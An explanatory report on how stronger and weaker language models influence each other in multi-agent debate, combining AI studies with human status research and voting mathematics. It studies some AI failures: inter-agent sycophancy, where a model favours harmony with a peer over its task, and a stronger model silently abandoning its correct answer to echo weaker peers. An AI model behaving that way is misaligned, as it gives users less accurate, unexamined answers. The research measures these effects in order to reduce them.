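# Deference and dominance between stronger and weaker AI models in mixed groups

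## Stronger and weaker models in one group

Language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, can influence one another when several of them work on the same question and can read each other's answers. A model defers when it drops its own answer for a peer's, and dominates when it keeps its answer and persuades the others to adopt it. Researchers call each model an agent and the usual exchange "multi-agent debate", although most of these debates are closer to comparing answers than to arguing opposing sides. Who defers to whom matters most when the models differ in ability, because such a group can lose a correct answer that one of its members already had.

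The stronger of two models is the one with higher accuracy when each does the task alone. A group is mixed if its members' solo accuracies clearly differ.

### Why developers mix models

The most obvious reason to combine stronger and weaker models is cost. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes pairing a cheaper Claude model, which carries out the task, with a more capable one that advises it. Anthropic notes that the advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the cheaper model produces most of the text at its lower price. Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, recommends the pairing for long jobs such as coding, where most steps are mechanical but a good plan matters a lot. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent guidance for the coding agent Codex, suggests GPT-5.4-mini for lighter work and GPT-5.5 for demanding work.

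A second reason is variety in the models' errors. A weaker model is worth including if it is right on questions that the stronger one gets wrong, and how often that happens depends on the task. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) combined three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. In mathematics, the two weaker models rarely solved a problem that Qwen had missed, and the mixed groups generally finished below Qwen's own level. On harmful requests, where the safe reply is often a refusal, the safest model sometimes gave an unsafe reply when another model did not. The mixed groups usually came to match the safest model, and Qwen and Llama together did better than either.

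Results were also uneven in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), where mixed teams of small open models did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. But a team combining Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B scored 62.0% on a hard arithmetic benchmark, while teams using only one of the two models scored 39.3% and 20.7%. Developers therefore need to test whether mixing models helps on their particular task.

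The third reason is that some models act as overseers, which accept, reject or score other models' answers. Any model that oversees the strongest one available must be its equal or weaker. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) traces multi-agent debate to this problem, since the early proposals had AI systems argue in front of a judge to expose hidden contradictions.

Which model in a group is stronger depends on what is measured. Among Yang and colleagues' three models, Qwen led in mathematics and Llama was the safest. The size of the gap between two models also varies by task. Wynn and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B individually on three benchmarks. The models scored 74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6% respectively on commonsense questions, and 93.2%, 76.4% and 34.2% on school mathematics. The gap between Llama and Mistral was about 15 points on the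 commonsense questions and about 42 on mathematics, while the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Llama was nearly the same on both. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of influence either. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired large and small models of the same family and found that the larger one had no systematic advantage in persuasion once the two models in a pair differed.

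### Four arrangements

Laustsen and colleagues used the smallest set-up that can show whether one model influences another. Two models answer separately, then one reads the other's answer and explanation and answers again. Larger groups repeat this step in different ways or leave it out.

In a simultaneous discussion, each model first answers alone and gives its reasons. It then receives the question again with every model's previous response, including its own, and writes an updated answer. All the models revise at once, so none receives another's revision until the next round. Wynn and colleagues ran two such rounds and took the majority of the final answers as the group's answer. Their prompt told each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which left the weight given to that advice up to each model.

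In a sequential discussion, the models speak one after another in a fixed order, and each reads all the earlier messages. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran groups of one stronger and two weaker models through four rounds, or twelve messages, and again took a majority of the last answers. Only the first message is independent. The transcript doesn't show what the second and third speakers would have answered alone, so readers can't tell from it whether those models agreed with an earlier answer or deferred to it. Xu and colleagues therefore collected solo answers from every model separately.

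In independent voting, each model answers alone and the most frequent answer wins. Since no model reads another's answer, none can defer, which makes the vote the natural baseline for any discussion. A fair baseline must also use the same amount of compute. Four models talking for four rounds produce sixteen answers, so Yang and colleagues compared such discussions with a vote over sixteen independent answers from a single model. A matched-budget vote uses independent answers from the same models as the discussion, with the same number of generations. Voting also has a weakness in mixed groups, because two weaker models that agree will outvote the stronger one in a group of three.

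In the fourth arrangement, one model makes the decision. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had five peers each write an answer with a supporting rationale. A "representative" model then read the question and the five opinions, in random order, and gave the final answer. In most conditions the researchers had instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer, so the results apply more directly to hostile peers than to honestly mistaken ones. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied a similar arrangement in which debaters argue and a judge decides. The outcome in these arrangements depends on how the deciding model treats what it reads, and that model need not be the strongest. In Anthropic's pairing, for example, the cheaper model consults the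 better one and then continues the task itself.

### Deference, dominance, conformity and sycophancy

Deference means that a model changes its answer towards a peer's after seeing it. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is a harmful flip, and a change from wrong to right is a corrective flip. The definition covers behaviour and not motive, because much of what looks like respect for a colleague may be a response to whatever text is in the prompt. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), researchers showed GPT-4o-mini a wrong draft on 64 questions that it answered correctly alone. It switched to a wrong answer on 17 of them when the draft was labelled as a teammate's and on 16 when it was labelled as an unverified tool's, compared with one when there was no draft. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a repeated wrong answer with no speaker attached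 changed the model's answer in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker.

Models sometimes change their answers even when they haven't seen their peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers. The copies changed their answers in 37% of cases. Reading a dissenting answer can also make a model more attached to its own, which Laustsen and colleagues found in 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task.

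It is usually reasonable for a weaker model to adopt a much stronger model's answer, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Deference is warranted when a reasoner who knew each member's reliability would also defer, and probability theory can express this standard as a formula. Judging a group only by its harmful flips, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, would overlook how often deference is sensible.

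A model dominates when the group adopts its answers in disagreements more often than its accuracy justifies. For example, even a very able model is dominant if it is right in 60% of its disagreements with its peers but the group adopts its answer in 80% of them. Weaker models can also dominate if there are enough of them or if they speak at the right moment.

Conformity means adopting an answer because most peers give it, whatever their ability. In a mixed group, the majority can disagree with the strongest member, as when two weaker models agree on an answer that a stronger one rejects. Ko and colleagues separate the effects of number and ability by varying the number of opposing peers in one experiment and their capability in another. Papers differ in how they use the term. Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" for cases where a model that had kept its own answer when merely asked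 to reconsider adopts any peer's answer. Their rate of 29.3% therefore does not measure how often models follow a majority.

Deference between models differs from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as alignment with a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly defines it as unwarranted agreement with users. A model is built to please its user, whereas a peer is another solver of the same problem, whose answer is evidence about the solution. Some researchers use the word for both. Yao and colleagues describe sycophancy between agents, in which a model puts harmony with another agent ahead of its assigned task. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) distinguishes conformity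 to a group from sycophancy towards a user but notes that signs of credibility affect both.

It is not yet clear whether the two share a cause. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter any sycophancy between models by telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they became more frequent. Agreeableness may never have been the main problem, or a line in a prompt may just be too weak to undo a trained habit.

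### One question, three models

In mechanical engineering, a key is a small piece of metal that locks a wheel or gear to its shaft. Xu and colleagues used an exam question that asks what criterion engineers use to select a key's profile dimensions from the standards. The correct answer is the shaft's diameter. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the stronger model, gave that answer when asked alone. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the weaker model, chose the key's thickness. The group consisted of two copies of Flash-Lite, which spoke first, and one of Flash, which spoke last.

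In the ordinary run, both weaker models answered with the thickness of the key. The stronger model then gave the same answer with a similar justification, and did not mention the correct answer it had given alone, the diameter of the shaft. All three kept the wrong answer to the end. The weaker models' answer had replaced the stronger model's correct one without any argument, so the transcript shows no disagreement.

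Xu and colleagues then repeated the discussion with one change, a prompt that made the stronger model less agreeable. The two weaker models opened as before, but this time the stronger model answered that the shaft's diameter comes first and the thickness follows from it. In the second round both weaker models deferred to it and switched to the diameter, which led the group to the right answer.

For the remaining case, suppose the solo answers had been reversed, with the two weaker models right about the shaft and the stronger one settled on the thickness. If the weaker models had deferred as before, the group would have reached the wrong answer.

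| Case | Stronger model alone | Weaker pair alone | Independent vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pair overrules the stronger model | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Deference saves the group | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Deference misleads the group (supposed) | wrong | right | right | wrong |

In both of the last two cases, the weaker models read a contrary answer from a better model and adopt it. The outcome depends only on whether that answer is correct. Deferring can still be a sound policy. Across the ten pairs of models that Xu and colleagues tested, the stronger model averaged 62.3% alone and the weaker 41.3%, so a weaker model with no other information should do better on average by following the stronger one.

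The stronger model's retreat is harder to defend. Its two opponents were copies of one model, run at a setting that makes output nearly repeatable, and the second had already read the first's response. Their agreement was therefore barely more than one opinion given twice, and anyone who knew this would have had little reason to yield. One transcript cannot show how common such retreats are, and Xu and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

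### Two questions, and the age of the models

These cases raise the questions of whether weaker models follow stronger ones regardless of who is right, and whether stronger models give up right answers under pressure from weaker ones. Each question needs its own answer because being persuasive and being hard to persuade are separate traits. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-3-27B was among the more persuasive models but also the most easily persuaded, while GPT-OSS-20B was persuasive and resisted persuasion.

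Any answer also needs a date and the names of the models, because much of the evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. The strongest model Wynn and colleagues used in 2025 was GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (November 2026) builds its mixed groups from Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4, and leaves out GPT-5-mini because it was too strong relative to the rest. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2 as an adviser to cheaper models, and nobody can confidently infer how that pairing behaves from experiments on Mistral-7B. Models of similar age also differ greatly. When Hao and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers with no peers present, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74% on the same benchmark.

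## What research on human groups says about status and influence

Sociologists and psychologists have studied for decades why some members influence a group's decisions more than others. Several of their theories are precise enough to test on any group whose members differ in ability. Their experiments also measure how much people defer to a higher-status partner, and the behaviour of models can be compared with these results.

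Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*, studied three-man United States Air Force bomber crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. A crew was more likely to accept a correct answer from its pilot than from its gunner. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, describe a wider pattern in which pilots influenced decisions more than navigators, and navigators more than gunners, even when the pilot's opinion was wrong.

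The same order appeared when the crews had to make up a story from ambiguous material, a task that has little to do with flying, where a pilot's authority makes sense. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, add that the pattern held across four tasks that differed widely in how they related to an officer's job. They also note that some navigators outranked their pilots, so a man's position in the crew could conflict with his military rank, which may explain some irregular results.

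### From a cue to influence

In the early 1950s, Robert Bales observed that strangers of equal status who solve problems together soon settle into a stable order, in which the same few people talk most, receive most approval and win most disagreements. Joseph Berger and his colleagues at Stanford first developed expectation states theory to explain this. Berger proposed that group members form performance expectations, meaning beliefs about how good each person's future contributions will be. Those beliefs affect whom members consult, how they judge what they hear and who gives way, and the resulting behaviour then seems to confirm the beliefs. The survey *Expectation States Theory* counts 19 branches of the theory that have developed since the 1960s.

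Status characteristics theory deals with groups whose members already differ in some socially valued way. In such groups, a status order appears almost at once. A status characteristic is any attribute whose states people value differently and associate with different levels of performance. *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) distinguishes two kinds. A specific characteristic, such as reading ability, creates expectations about a particular kind of task. A diffuse characteristic, such as sex, race or education, also creates a general expectation about how capable its holder is at almost anything. For a language model, a score on the task at hand would be a specific characteristic, while a title such as "senior expert" would be closer to a diffuse one.

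According to the theory, members notice an attribute that distinguishes them or one that bears on the task. They assume that those who rank higher on this attribute have more of the ability the task requires. Members who seem more able then get more chances to speak, make more suggestions, receive more praise for them and yield less often in disagreements.

The theory's least obvious assumption is that members will use an attribute with no known connection to the task. Berger and his co-authors call this the burden of proof, meaning that people treat a status difference as relevant unless they have a reason to think it isn't. A professor and a student both know that academic rank is unrelated to basketball skill, so rank should not affect who leads on the court. On an unfamiliar task, they have no reason to rule rank out, so the professor's rank counts by default. *Status Characteristics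 and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that applying this assumption contradicts the theory's concept of a general expectation, and proposes a reformulation whose predictions differ from the original theory's in many situations.

People in most groups see several cues at once, and these may conflict. According to the theory, people combine them all. Cues that point the same way strengthen the overall impression, though each additional one adds less, and opposing cues partly cancel out. *Status Characteristics and Performance* (1992) presents a rival view, that people rely on status only when they lack information about performance. If so, a group that knows its members' track records could safely ignore their titles.

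Much of the evidence in the 1980 review by Berger and colleagues suggests that people combine status cues with what they know about ability. In one experiment, participants learned who was better at the task, and this affected their behaviour less if their partner's education suggested the opposite ranking. In a study by Freese and Cohen, however, age had no effect once participants knew of two abilities that implied the opposite ranking. When Webster and Driskell partly repeated that study with race in place of age, race kept some of its effect. Knowledge of ability therefore seems to weaken the influence of status without reliably removing it.

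The theory applies only to groups whose members share a task with better and worse outcomes, want to succeed at it, and consider it legitimate to use one another's opinions. It is not meant to explain friendship, joking or hostility.

### The experiment with the sergeants

Natural groups contain too many cues to test such a chain, so Berger and his colleagues designed a standard experiment with only one. Two participants sit at consoles of buttons and lights, separated by partitions so that they never see each other. On every trial they look at a large rectangle made of small black and white rectangles and decide whether it contains more black or more white. The researchers chose patterns so evenly balanced that people pick white about half the time. But they tell participants that each pattern has a correct answer, that finding it takes an ability called "contrast sensitivity", and that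 this ability is unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent.

Each participant makes a first choice, learns the partner's first choice and then makes a final one. The machine controls what the lights show, so the researchers can stage disagreements at will. They emphasise that taking advice is legitimate and that only the final choice matters. The outcome measure is the stay rate, the share of disagreements in which a participant keeps the first choice. A high stay rate means the partner has little influence.

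In the version published in the *American Sociological Review* in 1972, Berger and colleagues tested 180 Air Force staff sergeants over 40 trials. Each sergeant believed that his partner was either an airman third class, ranked below him, or a captain, ranked above him. The partner supposedly came from a distant unit, which ruled out any direct chain of command. Some sergeants were also told how their score on the army's general classification test compared with their partner's, and the higher-ranked man always had the higher score. Others were told this and also that people with high scores did better at contrast sensitivity.

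| What the sergeant knew | Stay rate with an "airman" | Stay rate with a "captain" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% |
| Rank and test scores | 82% | 74% |
| Rank, test scores and their link to the task | 88% | 74% |

The sergeants gave way more often to the supposed captain than to the supposed airman in all three conditions. The extra information widened the gap, but only by making them give way less often to the airman. In interviews afterwards, sergeants had doubted that they differed much in ability from younger enlisted men, and Berger and colleagues suggest that the test scores may have removed this doubt.

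When the sergeants knew only their partner's rank, they kept their choice an average of 30.7 times against an airman and 28.7 times against a captain. Based on the published standard deviations, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors. This is weak evidence on its own, and it comes from the condition that most directly tests whether an unrelated rank affects behavior in a new task. The difference was about 2.7 standard errors when the sergeants also knew the test scores, and about 4.1 when they knew of the link to the task. No sergeant had a partner of his own rank, so the data cannot show whether captains made the sergeants less likely to keep their choice or airmen made them more likely to.

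Other experiments also found spillover. Moore (1968) told 85 junior college students that their partner attended either a high school or Stanford. About half of them also heard that students from the higher-status school did better at the task. The students deferred more to a partner from Stanford, and this extra information made no significant difference. The 1980 review lists further support from experiments on age, race and educational attainment.

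Because the patterns had no meaningful right answer, the stay rate cannot separate harmful flips from corrective ones. It measures how much influence a cue has, but only a task with known answers, like some of Torrance's, can show whether that influence makes the group's answers worse. Researchers have since adapted the design to language models.

### Putting numbers on status

The theory's mathematical form predicts the stay rate from the difference between what a person expects of themselves and of the partner:

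P(stay) = m + q(e_self − e_other)

Here m is the tendency to keep one's answer when neither member has an advantage, and q measures how strongly a difference in expectations changes that tendency. Each expectation e ranges from −1 to +1. Whitmeyer (1998), in *A Program for Calculating P(s) in Complex, Symmetric Status Structures*, gives typical values of about 0.65 for m among college students and 0.10 to 0.15 for q.

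The expectations come from chains of associations, called paths, that connect a person to success or failure at the task. Longer paths carry less weight. One formula in Whitmeyer's program sets the strength of a path with i links at 1 − exp(−2.618^(2−i)), which gives 0.63 for two links, 0.32 for three, 0.14 for four and 0.05 for five.

A single diffuse characteristic with no prior link to the task, such as rank in the sergeants' experiment, creates one path of four links and one of five. The paths' combined strength is 1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.054), or about 0.183. The higher-ranking member therefore has an expectation of +0.183 and the lower-ranking one −0.183, a difference of roughly 0.37. With m at 0.65 and q at 0.12, the higher-ranking member keeps a contested answer 69% of the time and the lower-ranking member 61%.

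The sergeants held to their own answers more often than that. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) estimates m at 0.789 and q at 0.060 for its experiment. With these values, the formula gives stay rates of 81% against an airman and 77% against a captain, compared with the observed 81% and 75% in the rank-only condition. This agreement is partly expected, because the two parameters come from the same experiment.

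An unrelated title raises or lowers the stay rate by a few percentage points. Most of the resistance to a partner comes from m, which does not depend on status. Under the typical values, even a person at the greatest possible disadvantage, a difference of −2, would keep their answer 41% of the time. But a member who knows only that the partner is more reliable does best by always deferring. The model therefore implies that people in these experiments, although they may defer for poor reasons, also defer too little when they have good reason to.

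The parameters do not transfer easily from one setting to another. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, analysed 26 experiments and found that theoretically unimportant details, such as the use of video or computers, changed the results. Their later analysis lists 28 experiments, with estimates of q from 0.005 to 0.220. In a computerised version of the experiment, m was about 0.13 lower and q about 0.05 lower than in the original, while q was higher in a video version.

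Researchers often drop participants who doubt the cover story, and Thye and Kalkhoff found that studies which excluded more people reported lower values of m. Excluding 15% of participants is associated with a baseline about four points lower than excluding nobody. The sergeants' experiment had the highest m of all 28, but the fact that it excluded nobody explains only part of the difference. Anyone who fits the formula to a new kind of group, including a group of models, should estimate both parameters for that group.

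### Approval, identity and assertiveness

People may also defer because the group rewards them for it. Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017), in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, study low-status members who accept a higher-status member's judgement despite disagreeing with it. They told 188 American adults that they had scored 3 out of 10 on a test while their two teammates had scored 6 and 7, and asked how the teammates would view them if they gave way in a disagreement or held firm. Participants expected deference to earn them some respect for being reasonable. In further experiments, higher-status members did give deferring members this respect, which made low-status members more committed to the group.

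The desire for approval affects a choice only when others will learn of it. In the standard experiment, the partner learns only the participant's first choice, so switching to the partner's answer earns no approval. The participant more likely switches because they expect the partner to be more competent. In an open discussion, both motives act together, and a member may state the group's answer while privately keeping their own.

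Shared identity can also rival rank as a source of influence. In *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence*, Beavan (2024) ran three experiments in which participants worked with two simulated partners. Group membership was based on invented thinking styles in the first experiment, home states in the second, and gender and race in the third. The second and third experiments partly supported the prediction that high-status partners would have more influence, mainly because of high-status partners from the participant's own group. Partners from that group had strong influence whatever their status.

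Psychologists also distinguish two routes to high rank. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White define prestige as standing that others freely grant to people whose skills they value and want to learn. They define dominance as rank gained through force or the threat of it. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) found that both routes led to influence in small groups of strangers working on a shared problem. Deference to prestige has some chance of being warranted because it follows perceived skill, but a threat is no evidence that the person making it is right.

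Henrich and Gil-White use "dominance" to mean a way of gaining influence, whereas this report has so far used it to mean an outcome among models. A prestigious member can reach that outcome without threatening anyone if the group overrates their skill.

Anderson and Kilduff (2009) showed how such overrating can arise, in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* They measured the personality trait of dominance, a tendency to be assertive and take charge. Assertive people gained influence largely because their teammates thought them competent, even when their ability did not justify that impression. Intimidation played little part. Assertive members spoke up more readily, and their teammates took this for skill. In one of the two studies, groups solved mathematics problems, and for 94% of the problems the final answer was the first one anyone proposed. A group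 that tries to follow its most competent member may therefore end up following its most assertive one.

### When groups make good use of their best member

Other experiments had more favourable results. In *The Effects of Member Expertise on Group Decision-Making and Performance*, Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) had three-person groups play Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. The groups gave extra weight to their best performers and did about as well as the best of three people working alone.

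*Collective Versus Individual Induction* found a similar but more mixed result on problems where people had to discover a rule. Groups of four matched the second-best of four independent individuals at finding correct hypotheses, and matched the best at avoiding implausible ones. Groups may therefore be better at rejecting a bad idea than at recognising a good one. In both experiments members could check a proposal against evidence that everyone could see, which isn't possible when judging a faint visual pattern, and this may be why ability mattered more than status or manner.

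### How weak a partner can be and still help

*Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied how pairs of people make visual judgements together. Both people saw two brief displays of striped patches, and each decided which display contained a patch with higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is how steeply their accuracy improves as the difference in contrast grows.

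Their model assumes that partners can tell each other how confident they are but cannot pass on the raw perception. Each person sees the true difference in contrast blurred by noise, and sensitivity is higher when the noise is smaller. Confidence is the perceived difference divided by the person's own noise, so on average it is proportional to s, with random variation of the same size for everyone. The pair adds the two confidences and takes whichever answer has more behind it. The average of the sum is proportional to s1 + s2, and its random variation is √2 times that of one person, because independent errors partly cancel. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

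s_pair = (s1 + s2)/√2

If person 1 is the better member, the pair does better than person 1 alone only when (s1 + s2)/√2 exceeds s1, which requires s2/s1 to be greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If person 2 has less than about 41% of person 1's sensitivity, the pair does worse than person 1 would alone.

The results fitted this rule. Pairs with similar sensitivity outperformed their better member as long as they could talk, even without feedback on whether their answers were right. When the researchers added noise to one person's display to create a large difference in sensitivity, the pair did worse than its better member.

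The threshold is a ratio of sensitivities, not of percentages correct. If the stronger member gets 84% of two-choice questions of a fixed difficulty right, then under the model's assumptions a partner at the threshold would get 66% of them right.

| Weaker member alone | Pair that adds confidences | Pair that weights by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 75% | 88% | 89% |
| 66% | 84% | 86% |
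| 60% | 81% | 85% |

The last column shows the sensitivity the pair could achieve if both members knew how reliable each one was and weighted their perceptions accordingly. This would be √(s1² + s2²), which is never lower than the better member's sensitivity. A weak partner does harm only because the pair accepts that partner's confidence without adjusting for reliability.

Both formulas assume the members make independent errors, and the pair gains less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The confidence-adding formula also assumes that members report their confidence on a common scale, so an overconfident weak partner would hurt the pair more than the table suggests.

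Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) then asked whether people adjust for differences in reliability. In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making across Cultures*, pairs in Denmark, Iran and China made visual judgements together. The researchers compared the weight members gave each other's opinions with the weight that would have produced the most correct answers. Weaker members gave their partner's opinion too little weight, and stronger members gave their partner's opinion too much. Both behaved as if they were more equally reliable than they were. This equality bias persisted when participants saw feedback on who was doing better, and when accurate answers earned them money.

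### Predictions for a mixed group

The theories disagree about what gives a member influence, so each makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

| Explanation | Prediction for a mixed group | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Status characteristics | Members follow the higher label, even one unrelated to the task | Swapping labels leaves influence unchanged |
| Respect for deferring | Low-status members yield more when others see their final answers | Private and visible answers show equal deference |
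| Shared identity | Members follow their own kind, even against higher rank | An outsider of equal rank has just as much influence |
| Apparent competence | Assertive members gain influence whatever their accuracy | Making all members equally assertive changes nothing |
| Recognised expertise | Groups approach their best member's level when they can check answers | Groups often reject correct answers that they could check |
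| Adding confidences | A partner below the 41% threshold lowers the pair's accuracy | Such a pair still matches or beats its better member |
| Equality bias | Weaker members yield too little and stronger ones too much | Members' weights match their reliability |

Some of these theories can hold at once, since a group might respond to both titles and assertiveness. They conflict most clearly when an experimenter truthfully tells a pair which member is better at the task. Status characteristics theory predicts that the weaker member will yield more and the stronger one less, while under the equality bias both will still weight their two opinions too equally. The theories diverge further if the label is false. Status characteristics theory then predicts that influence will move towards the weaker member, while the work on recognised expertise suggests that a group able to check its answers will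 move back towards the stronger one.

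## How to measure who follows whom

Testing these predictions on language models requires questions with known answers, which the sergeants' experiment lacked. With such questions, the same design also shows whether deference makes a model more or less accurate.

### The basic procedure

Each model first answers every question alone, then receives a peer's answer and answers again. The researcher keeps the questions on which the two models disagreed and sorts them by which model was right at the start.

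Solo answers need to be treated with caution because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions three times with an identical prompt, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. One remedy is to count a question as solvable alone only if the model gets it right in at least two of three attempts, as *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* does.

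Whether the second prompt includes the model's own first answer affects the result. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) recorded the probabilities that two models gave to each answer option. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 46% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93% when it also contained the model's own answer and the discussion so far. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the discussion. Researchers comparing two conditions should therefore include the first answer in the second prompt for both conditions or for neither.

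If a question has more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers. Of the 960 cases that Hao and colleagues counted as strict conformity in GPT-4o, 316 were moves from one wrong answer to another. These moves count as conformity but don't change accuracy.

### Adoption when the peer is right and when it is wrong

The corrective adoption rate, c, is the fraction of the time that a model adopts its peer's answer when the peer was right and the model was wrong. The harmful adoption rate, h, is the same fraction when the peer was wrong and the model was right. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, call the two rates "correction" and "subversion".

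If c is well above h, the model defers more readily to right answers than to wrong ones. If the rates are equal, it defers to both equally. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. When all six were right, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, it abandoned 95.5% of its right ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, but it was easier to mislead (18.4%) than to correct (5.0%).

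Even a model that yields much more readily to right answers can lose accuracy, because a good model has many more right answers to lose. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work this out for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions and then meets a source that contradicts every answer it gives. Its accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)c − ah

Accuracy therefore rises only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 90% accuracy, the model must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one. In one test, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy, corrected 70.0% of its errors and gave up 27.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

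Tang and Lin's source contradicted the model every time, so its disagreement gave no evidence about whether the model was wrong. A real peer of reasonable ability disagrees more often when the model is wrong. With such a peer, the threshold for c/h is the number of disagreements in which the model was right divided by the number in which the peer was right. If the model is 90% accurate, the peer is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the model is right in a disagreement on 18% of all questions and the peer on 8%, so c/h needs to exceed only 2.25.

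### When deference is warranted

The formula for warranted deference applies to someone who knows each model's accuracy but nothing else that bears on the question. It assumes that the models answer yes or no, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the models err independently. A model with accuracy p is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to give an answer when it is true as when it is false. These odds multiply across independent models, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The result is a weighted vote in which each model's weight is:

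w = log(p/(1 − p))

The answer with more total weight wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

A model with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20. Two models with 70% accuracy have a combined weight of 1.69, so the stronger model should keep its answer when they agree on a different one, and it will be right 62% of the time. Two models with 80% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.77, so the stronger model should give way to them. It is right in only 36% of such cases.

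With a single peer, the rule is that the weaker model should adopt the stronger one's answer in every disagreement, and the stronger model should never adopt the weaker one's. A weaker model that always follows this rule has c and h of 100%, so the difference between them is zero. That difference measures whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Comparing its choices with the formula shows whether it defers to the right peers. A weaker model can do better than the formula only by using further information, such as the quality of the peer's argument or its own confidence on that question.

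*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the rule to questions with K options. If a model's wrong answers are spread evenly across the other options, its weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, the model at 90% has a weight of 3.30 and the two at 70% have 3.89 together, so the stronger model should now defer when those two agree. Two models that err independently rarely choose the same wrong option, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

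In practice, nobody knows the accuracies exactly. A score of 90% on 50 test questions has a standard error of about four points, which puts the weight between roughly 1.8 and 2.8. That range includes the combined weight of two models at 80%, so 50 questions are too few to determine which side should defer. Berend and Kontorovich note that a perfect score on a short test gives an infinite weight. For small samples they analyse a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, but it cannot take full advantage of one very accurate member.

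### Errors that models share

The assumption most likely to fail is that models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a law question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

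Agreement between two weaker models is therefore weaker evidence than their weights suggest. Take the two models at 80% on yes-or-no questions again, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. They are both right with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ and both wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If ρ is zero, they are 16 times as likely to be both right as both wrong, but this falls to 9 times when ρ is about 0.22. The model at 90% also has 9 to 1 odds of being right, so if the other two agree on a different answer, it should keep its own when ρ is any higher. This assumes that its errors are independent of theirs.

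Measured correlations are often above 0.22. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine model judges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of correlated votes, which implies that n voters with average correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. By this formula, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

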